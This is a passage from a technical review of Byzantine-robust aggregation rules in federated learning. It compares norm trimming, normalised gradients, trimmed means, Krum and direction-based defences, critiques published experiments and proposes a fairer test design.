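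Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when a server misjudges the number of attackers. They considered rules that meet the robustness criterion described earlier for up to f̂ attackers when there are actually f among m clients. If f̂ is below f, they proved that the error can be arbitrarily large and that training can diverge. If f̂ is at least f, the constant in the criterion can't be smaller than

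f̂/(m − f − f̂),

and one rule they analysed comes within a constant factor of this. The bound grows with f̂, so a server also pays for guessing too high.

Their proof of this drawback uses an example much like the last row of the table of end points. A rule that tolerates f̂ attackers must return exactly what the other m − f̂ clients send whenever those clients all agree. It must therefore ignore f̂ honest clients who disagree with everyone else, because it can't tell them from attackers. In the running example, if eight of ten clients send θ, any rule of this kind designed for two attackers must output θ and end at 0, so the poor result in that row isn't unique to norm trimming.

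The results carry over to norm trimming only by analogy, because norm trimming doesn't meet the criterion, which requires the rule to return x when every honest client sends x. Attackers can send −x, which has the same norm as x, and if the server breaks ties by client number, it may keep all the attackers' updates.

Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. They used the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values of each parameter. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives test accuracy for the most and least heterogeneous divisions of the data.

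| Attackers (f) | Server's guess (f̂) | Most heterogeneous | Least heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training, while overestimating it by three lowered performance by 2 points with similar clients and 11 with very different ones. When there were no attackers, trimming lowered performance by up to 22 points. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) analysed the no-attacker case in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* and, according to Chen and colleagues, also found that performance falls as f̂, the estimated number of attackers, rises.

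The collapse at f̂ = 3 happens because the attackers send large random vectors. A norm filter would also collapse if h were too small, but not if l were too low. With h = 0.2, l = 0.1 and 20% of clients sending zeros, the step is still 86% of its proper length.

For the one-sided filter, Zhou and colleagues recommend setting the discarded fraction to an estimated upper bound on the share of attackers. This advice is risky for two-sided trimming with l = h, because raising the estimate by one percentage point discards two more percentage points of updates. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers and the server sets l = h = 0.3. Then 2α + h + l = 1, and attackers who send mid-sized updates can stop training completely, whereas with l = h = 0.2 they could only have slowed it.

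Random sampling of clients makes the choice harder. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that robust rules depend on the share of attackers among the clients active in a round, not among all clients. In a round with few clients, trimming may remove too few malicious values, or it may remove honest ones that the server needs. The warning is about the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, but it applies equally to trimming by norm.

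Suppose 20% of a very large population are attackers and the server samples 20 clients per round. In about 37% of rounds it will draw more than four attackers, and h = 0.2 then isn't enough to remove them all if they send long vectors. To reduce that risk to 1% of rounds, the server has to discard the eight longest updates. If it also discards the eight shortest, only four remain, and in a typical round the four attackers can take all four places by sending updates of middling length. With 500 clients per round, the attackers' share varies much less, and trimming about 24% from each end gives the same 1% risk. Attackers who send updates of middling length then leave a step of about 0.22g.

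## How two-sided trimming has been tested

Basharat and colleagues tested TNBS on Spambase and MNIST with 20 clients, four of them attackers. They divided the training data by label, so on Spambase four clients held only spam and 16 held only non-spam. The clients used the fairness-weighted loss with q = 1 and a step size of 1, and added Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 to their gradients for privacy. The attackers reversed their gradients (sign-flipping), computed them from wrong labels (label-flipping), or sent Gaussian vectors of scale 100.

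In the main result, at q = 1, TNBS reached 92.0% accuracy with a variance of 116 across clients, while NBS, the one-sided filter, reached 89.1% with a variance of 350. If one client in five holds spam and all the variance comes from the accuracy gap between spam and non-spam clients, that gap is about 27 points with TNBS and 47 points with NBS.

But none of the three attacks is a small-norm attack, so the experiments don't test the lower cut against the attacks it is meant to remove. A logistic regression on Spambase has 58 parameters, one for each of 57 features plus a constant, so a Gaussian attack vector has a norm of about 760 if 100 is the standard deviation of each coordinate, or about 76 if 100 is the variance. Sign-flipping doesn't shorten a gradient. Label-flipping tends to lengthen it once the model has learned the true labels, because the wrong labels then produce large errors.

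Basharat and colleagues also don't report p, the parameter that sets how many updates TNBS discards. It was probably at least 0.4, since a smaller value would leave at least one of the four Gaussian vectors in the average.

### Where the improvement could come from

If both rules discard the four longest updates, they remove all the Gaussian vectors and protect the model equally well. NBS then averages the 16 honest updates. TNBS with p = 0.4 also discards the four shortest, which are all honest, and averages the other 12. Any benefit from the lower cut must therefore come from dropping honest clients.

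That is possible, because the shortest updates tend to come from the clients the model already fits best, and dropping them gives the others more weight. In the running example, when attackers send very long vectors, the one-sided filter ends at θ = 2.5 and two-sided trimming at 3.33. Compared with the one-sided filter, trimming raises the majority's loss from about 3 to about 6 and lowers the minority's from about 28 to about 22, which narrows the gap by about a third.

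The same effect could explain the higher accuracy on Spambase. About 40% of the dataset's emails are spam, but only 20% of the clients held spam. If the test emails had the usual mix, giving the spam clients more weight would probably have raised overall accuracy. This conjecture is easy to check by running both rules with no attackers. If TNBS is still more accurate, its lead does not come from defending against attacks.

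The effect could reverse under a small-norm attack. If the four attackers send zeros, their updates rank lowest by norm, and the four highest-ranked updates all come from honest clients. At most four honest clients hold spam, and the fairness-weighted loss increases the norm of their updates when the model performs poorly on their data. TNBS could therefore discard every client that holds spam, so its fairness under large-norm attacks doesn't predict its fairness under small-norm ones.

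### Two entries that match an earlier table

Basharat and colleagues say their table shows results under the Gaussian attack. Two of its NBS entries are identical to entries in the H-nobs paper by Zhou and colleagues. The H-nobs entries come from runs with no attack, in which the server discarded the longest 20% of updates.

| q | NBS in the TNBS paper, Gaussian attack | NBS in the H-nobs paper, no attack |
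|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% (396) | 92.5% (396) |
| 0.5 | 92.3% (368) | 92.3% (368) |
| 1 | 89.1% (350) | 91.9% (331) |

In the first two rows, the accuracy and variance match to every printed digit. The experiments, as described, differ in several ways besides the attack. Zhou and colleagues gave spam to eight clients and non-spam to 12, and added no privacy noise. At q = 0.5 they used a step size of 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, whereas Basharat and colleagues report a step size of 1.

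Those two entries can't be used as evidence of how NBS performs under a Gaussian attack, or as a baseline for TNBS, until the settings that produced them are known. The entries at q = 1 differ, so the match doesn't directly affect the main comparison.

That comparison is also weak because the variance can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the rule. In the H-nobs experiments at q = 1, NBS had a variance of 265 under sign-flipping and 94 under inner product manipulation with ε = 50. Zhou and colleagues class both as large-norm attacks, and NBS kept its accuracy above 90% under both. Yet the variance differed almost threefold, about as much as it differs between NBS and TNBS. The variance of 94 is also lower than TNBS's 116, though it was measured on a more balanced split of the data.

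### How privacy noise affects the lower cut

When a client adds noise z to its gradient g, with independent noise of variance s² in each of the d coordinates, the expected squared norm of the update is

E‖g + z‖² = ‖g‖² + d·s².

With d = 58 and s² = 0.2, the noise alone has a norm of about √11.6, or 3.4. An honest update therefore almost never has a norm near zero, even when the model fits the client's data perfectly. This makes zero updates and short reversed gradients easier to catch with the lower cut if the attacker sends them without noise.

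*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023) uses this regularity as a defence. Its server accepts an update only if the squared norm lies between

d·s² − 3s²√(2d) and d·s² + 3s²√(2d),

a range that contains about 99.7% of pure-noise vectors when d is large. For the 58-parameter model, this allows norms from about 2.3 to 4.2. For the 431,080-parameter LeNet used in the CGE experiments, the same noise gives a range of only 292.7 to 294.6. The server knows the noise variance in advance, so attackers can't shift these limits, and the server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers to set them.

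The test works only if the noise is much larger than the gradient, so the protocol scales each example's gradient to length 1 and uses small batches, typically of 8 or 16 examples. With a batch of 8, the summed gradient has a norm of at most 8, which is far below LeNet's noise norm of about 294 but could exceed the Spambase model's 3.4. The server also checks whether an update's coordinates are distributed like the noise, which catches some malformed updates that have the right norm. It replaces an update that fails either check with zero.

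*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* acknowledges that an attacker can pass both checks by adding the prescribed noise to a small malicious gradient. The paper therefore adds a later stage in which the server uses a few labelled examples it holds to judge gradient direction.

TNBS has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker sends only noise, with no gradient. The table gives an approximate calculation for the Spambase model.

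| Norm of the honest gradient | Typical norm after adding noise | Chance that a noise-only update is longer than an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1% |

As long as honest gradients have a norm of 3 or more, the lower cut should catch most noise-only attackers. Once honest gradient norms fall to 1 or less, the ranking of updates by norm is close to random. This is likely to happen late in training, since gradients shrink but the noise doesn't. The problem starts sooner in a larger model. With LeNet and the same noise variance, even a gradient of norm 24 adds only about 1 to an update's norm of 294.

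When the ranking is random, trimming makes the average noisier without reducing the attackers' share of it. With 20 clients, four of them sending only noise, the server keeps 12 updates, of which 2.4 on average come from attackers. The average therefore still contains 0.8g, the same as with no defence. But the server averages 12 noise vectors instead of 20, which raises the norm of the random part of the step from 0.76 to about 0.98.

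An attacker can also send −g plus the prescribed noise. Because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, this update has the same distribution of norms as an honest one, and no filter based on norm can separate them.

### What SignGuard's experiments show about a lower limit

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard against eight attacks, more than Basharat and colleagues used, but none involved sending zeros. Their main experiments had 50 clients with similar data, ten of them attackers, and covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

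One of the tested attacks, "A Little Is Enough" with z = 0.3, probably did send short vectors. In this attack, the attackers subtract 0.3 standard deviations (σ) from the honest mean (μ) in every coordinate. If positive and negative means are about equally common, the malicious update's expected squared length is μ² + 0.09σ² per coordinate, compared with μ² + σ² for an honest update. When σ is larger than μ, as Xu and colleagues say it usually is, the malicious update is between 0.3 and 0.74 times as long as an honest one. Clients with similar data should send updates of similar length, so the attackers' updates would be shorter than most.

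On CIFAR-10, this attack cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 93.2% to 55.9%. The attackers' updates are short compared with individual honest updates, but not compared with the average of those updates, because honest noise largely cancels in the average. The attackers all push the same way, so even vectors this short can hurt a plain average. Suppose that in every coordinate the honest mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 10. The attackers then shift each of their coordinates by 3, and with 20% attackers the average shifts by 0.6, more than half the honest mean.

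SignGuard kept 92.9% accuracy under the same attack, accepting 95% of honest updates and no malicious ones. The lower norm limit explains little of this result, since the malicious updates were at least 0.3 times as long as honest ones, well above the limit of 0.1 times the median. Xu and colleagues' ablation supports this. They switched parts of the defence on and off in a version of SignGuard that also compares the directions of updates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

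| Parts in use | Random vectors | Reversed and lengthened gradients | "A Little Is Enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limits | 47.4% | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| Clustering | 88.4% | 25.3% | 88.2% |
| Clipping | 55.3% | 54.3% | 46.0% |
| Norm limits and clustering | 93.2% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Clustering and clipping | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| All three | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |

With the norm limits alone, accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack was 56.7%, almost the same as with no defence. Most of the protection came from clustering, which groups updates by their signs and directions. When the server used clustering without clipping, the norm limits helped greatly, especially against reversed gradients that the attackers had made 100 times as long. Once the server also clipped updates, the norm limits made no clear difference.

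The ablation doesn't isolate the lower limit, because Xu and colleagues switched both limits on and off together. Its attacks also barely test the lower limit. When the norm limits were in use, the reversed gradients were three times their original length, which put them at the upper limit.

The result for random vectors is hard to explain. As described, these vectors had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and the network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, so each vector would have a norm of about 1,670. The upper limit should have removed them unless honest norms were above about 550, yet accuracy with the norm limits alone was close to the 44.5% of an undefended average. Some detail of the attack or the training may differ from the description, which makes the first row of the table weaker evidence than it appears.

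SignGuard's results also show that a norm limit can do little against updates of ordinary length. When attackers on CIFAR-10 reversed their gradients without rescaling them, the basic version of SignGuard accepted 39% of malicious updates and 69% of honest ones. If every honest gradient were g, the resulting step would be about 0.75g, compared with 0.6g for a plain average. Accuracy was 88.6%, against 79.6% for the plain average. The version that also compares directions accepted 10% of the malicious updates and reached 92.5% accuracy.

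Xu and colleagues report the best accuracy each method reached at any point in training. An attack that doubled the number of rounds needed could leave that figure almost unchanged. When clients have similar data, zero gradients mainly slow training, so a test of a lower limit on the norm also needs to measure speed.

### A recent test that came close

Sun and colleagues discuss TNBS in *FUSE* but include only the one-sided H-nobs in their experiments. One of their attacks would have been a good test of TNBS's lower cut. In each round, four attackers joined ten honest clients, and each attacker sent −μ, the negative of the mean honest update. The norm of this mean can't exceed the average norm of the honest updates, and it is usually smaller when clients have different data.

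On CIFAR-10, H-nobs fell to 12.2% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, while plain averaging of the same fairness-weighted updates reached 76.5%. The H-nobs figure averages the three of five runs that finished; the other two collapsed earlier. When the attackers sent −3μ instead, H-nobs reached 57.1%, so the shorter version of the same vector did far more damage to the one-sided filter.

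Two-sided trimming might have fixed this or made it worse, depending on small differences in the length of the attackers' updates. With 14 updates, the server discards the four shortest and the four longest and averages the other six. If the attackers' updates are the four shortest, the server removes them all. If they are of middling length, all four remain alongside only two honest updates, and the step is about −g/3 when honest clients agree, so training runs backwards.

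### What a decisive test would look like

A useful test would hold the upper cut fixed and change only the lower one. With 20 clients and four attackers, the server could discard the four longest updates in every run, along with zero, two, four or six of the shortest. The version with no lower cut is the one-sided filter, so any difference from it would come from the lower cut. The server should average over only the updates it keeps. The test should also include plain averaging, since it has beaten the one-sided filter under several attacks that use short updates.

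| Each attacker sends | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| Its honest gradient | Measures the harm trimming does when nobody attacks |
| Zero | The simplest case the lower cut should handle |
| −0.5μ, the honest mean reversed and halved | Tests short updates that point the wrong way |
| Noise only, at the level honest clients add | Tests a free-rider that knows the privacy rule |
| −μ, rescaled to the median honest norm | Tests an attacker that avoids both cuts |
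| Gaussian vectors of scale 100 | Confirms that the upper cut works |

Trimming should stay on in runs without attackers, because the operator of a real server doesn't know which rounds are free of attackers, so the server would trim those too and discard honest updates. Sun and colleagues turned screening off in their runs without attackers, so H-nobs got exactly the same accuracy as plain averaging.

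The step size needs to be tuned separately for each rule, because a larger step can offset the slowdown caused by zero gradients that pass a one-sided filter. If every rule uses the same step size, two-sided trimming may do better only because its steps are longer. The fairest choice is to tune each rule without attackers and then keep its step size fixed, since a server can't know which attack to expect. A second set of runs could tune the step size for each attack. If the lower cut has no advantage in those runs, its earlier advantage came only from correcting the step size.

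The test should use both evenly mixed data and data divided by label, with and without privacy noise. For the divided data, the number of attackers from each group should vary, because the result may depend on how many honest spam clients remain. Besides final accuracy, the results should include the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy, the accuracy for each honest client, and a record of whose updates each cut discards. Sun and colleagues kept such a record for H-nobs on CIFAR-10. Over seven attacks, H-nobs rejected 35% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, and 91% under the attack where this rate was highest.

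Each comparison needs repeated runs in which the rules face the same data split, attackers and random noise. Sun and colleagues used five runs, and point out that with so few, their exact significance test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. Six runs would lower that limit to about 0.03, and ten to 0.002. Runs that collapse should count as failures, because averaging only the runs that finish makes an unstable rule look better than it is.

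Testing all of this on Spambase would take 1,200 runs of a 58-parameter model, covering plain averaging and four lower cuts, six kinds of behaviour, two data splits, noise on or off, and ten repeats. A laptop could finish these runs in hours, even with some tuning. Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 could then show whether the pattern holds for larger models.

Sun and colleagues use the fairest summary measure, which is each rule's accuracy under its worst attack in each run, averaged over the runs. According to earlier calculations, worst-case accuracy will be highest with no lower cut. If a lower cut gives higher worst-case accuracy after tuning, without excluding the clients that the model serves worst, that would be good evidence for TNBS.

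## Defences that do not depend on norm alone

A norm filter can't distinguish g from −g because they have the same length. Other defences also use signs, directions, the distances between updates or the clients' losses. These defences differ widely in how they treat a zero vector and a short reversed gradient.

### Giving every update the same length

Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, keep every update but erase the differences in length. In their algorithm, Fed-NGA (Federated Normalized Gradients Algorithm), the server divides each update by its own norm before averaging:

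θ ← θ − η Σ pᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖,

where pᵢ is client i's share of the training data. Every update then has length 1. The table compares the resulting step with those of earlier rules when 20% of clients are attackers, all honest clients send g, and Fed-NGA counts a zero vector as zero. Fed-NGA's entries are fractions of the step it would take without attackers.

| Each attacker sends | Plain average | One-sided filter | Two-sided trimming | Fed-NGA |
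|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| −0.01g | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| −g, of middling length | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| −50g | −9.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A reversed gradient one hundredth as long as an honest one hardly affects a plain average, but under Fed-NGA it counts as much as the honest one. The benefit is that long vectors no longer have extra influence. Fed-NGA's worst entry is 0.60, better than the worst entry of any other rule in the table.

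A zero vector has no direction, and dividing it by its norm means dividing zero by zero. The published algorithm makes no exception for this case. In standard computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", and so is any sum that includes it, so a single zero update could corrupt the whole model. An honest client could cause this by accident, like the two minority clients at θ = 10. The server therefore needs a rule for zero updates. It can include them in the average as zeros, which gives the 0.80 in the table, or discard them and average the rest, which restores the full step. Attackers can get around either rule by sending a tiny reversed vector instead.

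The weights pᵢ are another weak point, because under Fed-NGA an attacker that overstates the size of its dataset gets more weight in the aggregate. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) warn in *FedSECA* that a server can't rely on the dataset sizes that malicious clients report, so *FedSECA* weights all clients equally.

Zuo and colleagues prove convergence under two sets of assumptions. The stronger result has no error floor, but it requires honest gradients to point in similar directions. Without gradient noise, and with every honest gradient within an angle φ of the average gradient, its condition simplifies to

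(1 − α) cos φ > α.

The left side is the least that honest votes can contribute in the right direction, and the right side is the most that attackers can subtract. With 20% attackers, φ must stay below about 75 degrees. The running example violates this condition near the optimum, where the minority's gradients point opposite to the majority's.

The other theorem allows any bounded disagreement but leaves an error. If honest gradients lie within D of the average and their noise is at most σ, the best choice of the theorem's free parameter limits the long-run gradient norm to

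8(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² · (σ + D).

With 20% attackers, the factor in front is about 18. Zuo and colleagues say the error can be as small as σ + D when there are no attackers, but they omit a factor on the other side of their inequality, and the formula actually gives 8(σ + D).

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers, Fed-NGA reached 54.5% accuracy without an attack, 51.2% to 52.1% under four attacks, and 29.2% under a fifth, in which attackers send the same value in every coordinate. Plain averaging fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, under all five. Two of the attacks reverse gradients. The reversed vectors were probably long, because 30% attackers can flip the sign of a plain average only if their vectors are more than 2.3 times as long as the honest mean. Length makes no difference to Fed-NGA, so these results should also hold for short reversed vectors, although vectors of exact zeros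 remain untested.

Fed-NGA's accuracy is identical under the two reversal attacks on CIFAR-10, and again on MNIST, as expected if the attacks differ only in length. But the running times also match to every printed digit, so the same runs may appear twice.

Normalising also removes the extra influence of clients whose data the model fits badly. In the running example, each client's gradient becomes +1 or −1. The six majority clients outweigh the two minority clients everywhere between 0 and 10, so the model ends at θ = 0 even without attackers. Two attackers can't move it from there, whichever sign they send. Fed-NGA is stable in this example, but it settles 2.5 away from the honest optimum.

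Zuo and colleagues found that normalising did not reduce overall accuracy. Without an attack, Fed-NGA beat plain averaging by 1.3 to 5.4 points on three image datasets. Accuracy can still fall for a small group of clients without this showing in the overall figure.

### Sorting the values of each parameter

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the k highest and the k lowest of the m values the server received and averages the rest. It ranks signed values, not magnitudes, so −3 comes below 0.

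Whether a zero survives depends on where the honest values lie. Take ten clients, two of them attackers that send zeros, with k = 2:

- If the honest values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the zeros are the two lowest values. The server drops them along with 7 and 8, and the output is 3.5. The honest mean is 4.5.
- If the honest values are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the server drops −3, −2, 4 and 5. Both zeros stay, and the output is 0.83. The honest mean is 1.13.

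All the zeros survive if at least k honest values lie on each side of zero. This is probably common, because honest values often vary between clients by more than their mean, as Xu and colleagues observed when designing SignGuard.

Suppose 20% of a large number of clients are attackers, and for each parameter the server drops the highest 20% and lowest 20% of values and averages the rest. For some parameter, the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the attackers send zero and σ is more than about 1.5μ, the server keeps all the zeros. They make up a third of the values it averages, so the result is 0.67μ, compared with 0.8μ for a plain average. If the attackers send −0.5μ and σ is more than about 2.2μ, the result is 0.5μ, compared with 0.7μ for a plain average.

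The trimmed mean does much better when honest values share a sign and lie close together. It then removes zeros and reversed values of any size, so its output is close to μ. The values it removes include those from reversed gradients of moderate length, the attack that does the most damage to two-sided norm trimming. The trimmed mean therefore protects the parameters on which honest clients clearly agree, but it can slow training of the others more than plain averaging would.

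A small-norm version of the "A Little Is Enough" attack can also reverse a step under the trimmed mean. Suppose μ = 0.1σ for every parameter. If the attackers send μ − 0.67σ, their updates are a little over half as long as a typical honest one and only just avoid the lower cut. The trimmed mean is then about −0.12σ, while a plain average is about −0.03σ.

The server drops gradients from clients with unusual data when their values are the highest or lowest. In the running example with two zeros, the minority's gradients are the lowest values for any θ below 10, so the server drops them along with two of the majority's. The rest average 0.67θ, and the model ends at 0.

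### Picking the update with the closest neighbours

Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of attackers the server expects. The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. This favours a vector in the middle of the others, which can be a zero vector.

Suppose each honest client sends g plus independent noise with variance s² in each of d coordinates. The expected squared distances are:

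- between two honest updates, 2ds², because both contain noise;
- between a zero vector and an honest update, ‖g‖² + ds², because only one contains noise.

The zero vector is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other once

‖g‖² < ds².

Several zero updates score even better under Krum, because the distance between them is zero. With 20 clients, four of which send zeros, Krum adds up 14 squared distances for each update. A zero update scores 11(‖g‖² + ds²), because its distances to the other three zeros add nothing. As long as ‖g‖² is at least ds², an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is 28ds². Krum therefore selects a zero update until ‖g‖² exceeds about 1.55ds².

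This condition is easy to meet in a large model. LeNet has 431,080 parameters, so with noise of only 0.01 per coordinate, s√d is about 6.6, and four zeros win unless the true gradient is longer than about 8.2. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues name high dimension as one of two root causes of why robust rules struggle with heterogeneous data. The other is the difference between honest gradients, which acts much like noise here because it also spreads the honest updates apart.

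When Krum selects a zero vector, the model does not change in that round, whereas zeros would only shorten the step of a plain average. A short reversed vector does more harm. If the four attackers send −0.5g, their squared distance to an honest update is 2.25‖g‖² + ds², so Krum selects one of their vectors while ‖g‖² is below about 0.69ds². The model then takes a step of −0.5g, with no honest contribution. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover either case, because Blanchard and colleagues assume that the true gradient is longer than a multiple of s√d.

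In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, Krum was less accurate than plain averaging even when every client was honest. It reached 36.2% on TinyImageNet, an image-classification task with 200 classes, and 40.8% on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging reached 55.7% and 49.1%. Under inner product manipulation on TinyImageNet, Krum's accuracy fell to 0.5%, the same as random guessing, so it probably kept selecting the attackers' vectors.

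A client with unusual data sends an update that is far from most others, so Krum rarely selects it. In the running example, the six majority clients send identical updates, and Krum always selects one of these. The model goes straight to θ = 0, whether or not the other four clients are honest.

### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the length of either vector, so a test based on cosine similarity can catch a reversed gradient however short the attacker makes it.

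Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-FL*, combine such a test with an upper limit on norms. Their system fine-tunes language models on small devices, which train less and send fewer coordinates as they heat up. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It discards updates whose norm exceeds the median norm by more than 2.5 times the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median.
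2. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining update and a running average of earlier steps, using only the coordinates that client sent, and discards the update if the result is below −0.05.
3. It clips the largest coordinates of the updates that remain.
4. It averages each coordinate over the clients that sent it.

A short gradient that points directly against recent steps scores −1 and fails. A zero vector scores 0, because a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero, and that score passes. There is also no lower norm limit that would exclude it.

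If an attacker sends no coordinates, step 4 leaves it out and the average doesn't change. Explicit zeros dilute the average. They can count for more than they would in a plain average because honest clients send only some of their coordinates. Suppose eight honest clients each send a quarter of their coordinates, spread evenly, so that the server receives two honest values per coordinate. Two attackers that send zeros for every coordinate halve the average. If they respect the system's limit of half the coordinates and cover different halves, the average falls to two thirds of what it would be without them.

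Noise makes the direction test less reliable. If an honest update has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 in each coordinate, its similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.1. A reversed gradient with the same noise scores −0.1 and fails the test. If the standard deviation is 25, the reversed gradient scores −0.04 and passes. A higher threshold would reject it, but honest updates with that much noise would score only 0.04.

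Benjamin and colleagues also object that a few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, so an attacker can copy those and corrupt the rest. Suppose 1% of the coordinates account for 60% of an update's squared length. An attacker that copies these and flips the signs of the other 99% still gets a similarity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, well above Thermo-FL's threshold.

FedSECA compares signs instead. For each pair of updates, it calculates the share of coordinates whose signs agree minus the share whose signs disagree, which is −0.98 in this example. A client that disagrees with more clients than it agrees with gets no vote on the direction of the step. Short reversed gradients therefore lose their vote if most honest clients agree with one another. A zero vector has no signs and also gets a weight of zero. The server then uses only the individual values whose sign matches the vote.

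Benjamin and colleagues designed FedSECA partly to keep honest clients with unusual data, which they say rules such as Krum discard. But an honest minority can also lose a vote on signs. In the running example with two zeros, each majority client agrees with six clients, counting itself, and disagrees with two, while each minority client agrees with two and disagrees with six. The minority therefore gets no vote, and the server ignores its gradients because they have the wrong sign. Thermo-FL's test also rejects these gradients because they point against recent steps. Both methods end at θ = 0.

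Shrestha and colleagues tested Thermo-FL by fine-tuning a 500-million-parameter language model on two question-answering tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). They simulated 80 clients, 20% of them attackers, and sampled ten per round. In one attack, the attackers reversed their updates and tripled their length. In the other, they chose from several methods, including noise and scaling. Neither attack used zeros or deliberately shortened gradients. The table shows accuracy on both tasks. The first row shows results for a plain average of partial updates, and the last shows results for the two tests with clipping added.

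| Defence | GSM8K, no attack | GSM8K, reversed | BoolQ, no attack | BoolQ, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 26.7% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| Norm limit | 32.9% | 30.6% | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Norm limit and direction test | 27.7% | 25.4% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| Full Thermo-FL | 33.7% | 31.1% | 72.3% | 71.2% |

The norm limit accounts for most of the improvement under attack, as expected against tripled vectors. Adding the direction test gained 1.8 points on BoolQ but lost about 5 on GSM8K, with or without an attack. Without an attack, the model scored 27.7% on GSM8K, barely above its 27.4% before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the test was rejecting useful honest updates. It is less clear why clipping, which comes after the test, would recover the whole loss. Each setting has only one figure, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

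### Comparing several statistics at once

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises each client's update in a short list of statistics. The list includes three kinds of norm, each layer's share of the total norm, the mean, variance and skewness of the coordinates, the proportion of coordinates close to zero, and the share of the total held by the largest coordinates. The server takes the median of each statistic across clients and measures how far each client's list is from these medians. It discards updates that are unusually far away and averages the rest.

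Three kinds of statistics in the list divide by zero when computed for a zero vector, even though its zero norm and near-zero coordinates should make it stand out. Unless the software handles the division by zero, the results are again "not a number". In common numerical libraries, the median of a list containing such a value is also "not a number", and comparing it with a threshold gives "false". One zero update could then stop the server from flagging anyone, while other attackers send vectors of any length. Adding a small constant to the denominators would prevent the division by zero.

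With that repair, TinyGuard works much like a two-sided norm filter. The published formula adds up the differences without first putting the statistics on a common scale, so the largest statistic dominates the total. This is usually the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For a model with 431,080 parameters, that sum is about 500 times the Euclidean norm if the coordinates are normally distributed. The server will therefore flag zeros and very short reversed gradients when honest updates have similar lengths, but may keep them when honest lengths vary widely.

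A reversed gradient of ordinary length is much harder to detect. Changing every sign affects only the mean and the skewness. If the coordinates are spread symmetrically around zero, both are zero and −g has the same statistics as g. This contradicts the claim by Mahdavi and colleagues that an attacker can't be both effective and undetected. They searched for malicious updates with honest-looking statistics, and the best-hidden ones had a similarity of only 0.07 to the direction the attacker wanted. The search covered only malicious updates exactly as long as an honest one, so it didn't include small-norm attacks.

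In tests on MNIST with 50 clients, 20% of them attackers, TinyGuard averaged 96.7% accuracy over four attacks, compared with 95.9% for the trimmed mean and 75.8% for Krum. The attacks were random noise, reversed gradients, gradients scaled to five times their length, and wrong labels. The results tables don't include the average accuracy without a defence, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. On two small image transformers, the trimmed mean did slightly better than TinyGuard on average.

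Other figures are hard to interpret. Mahdavi and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy on MNIST with reversed gradients in one table and 67.8% in another, for what appears to be the same setting. They also report a detection precision of about 0.80 in every test, even with a threshold four times as lenient. With 20% attackers, a server that never flagged anyone would classify 80% of clients correctly, so the 0.80 figure is good evidence of detection only if it measures the share of flagged clients that were attackers.

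Mahdavi and colleagues say the filter leaves training unchanged when nobody attacks. But if the lengths of honest updates follow a normal distribution and account for most of the distance, the recommended threshold flags about one honest client in ten, those with the longest and shortest updates. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 30.6% when they made the clients' data much more uneven. They attribute the drop to the data rather than the defence, but confirming that would require a comparison with unfiltered averaging.

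### Learning how much weight to give each client

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* treats each client's weight as something to learn during training. Its method, FedLAW, uses two exchanges per round:

1. The server collects gradients, takes a trial step with the current weights and sends the trial model to the clients.
2. Each client returns its loss and gradient at the trial model.
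3. The server raises the weight of clients whose original gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and lowers the weight of clients that report a high loss.
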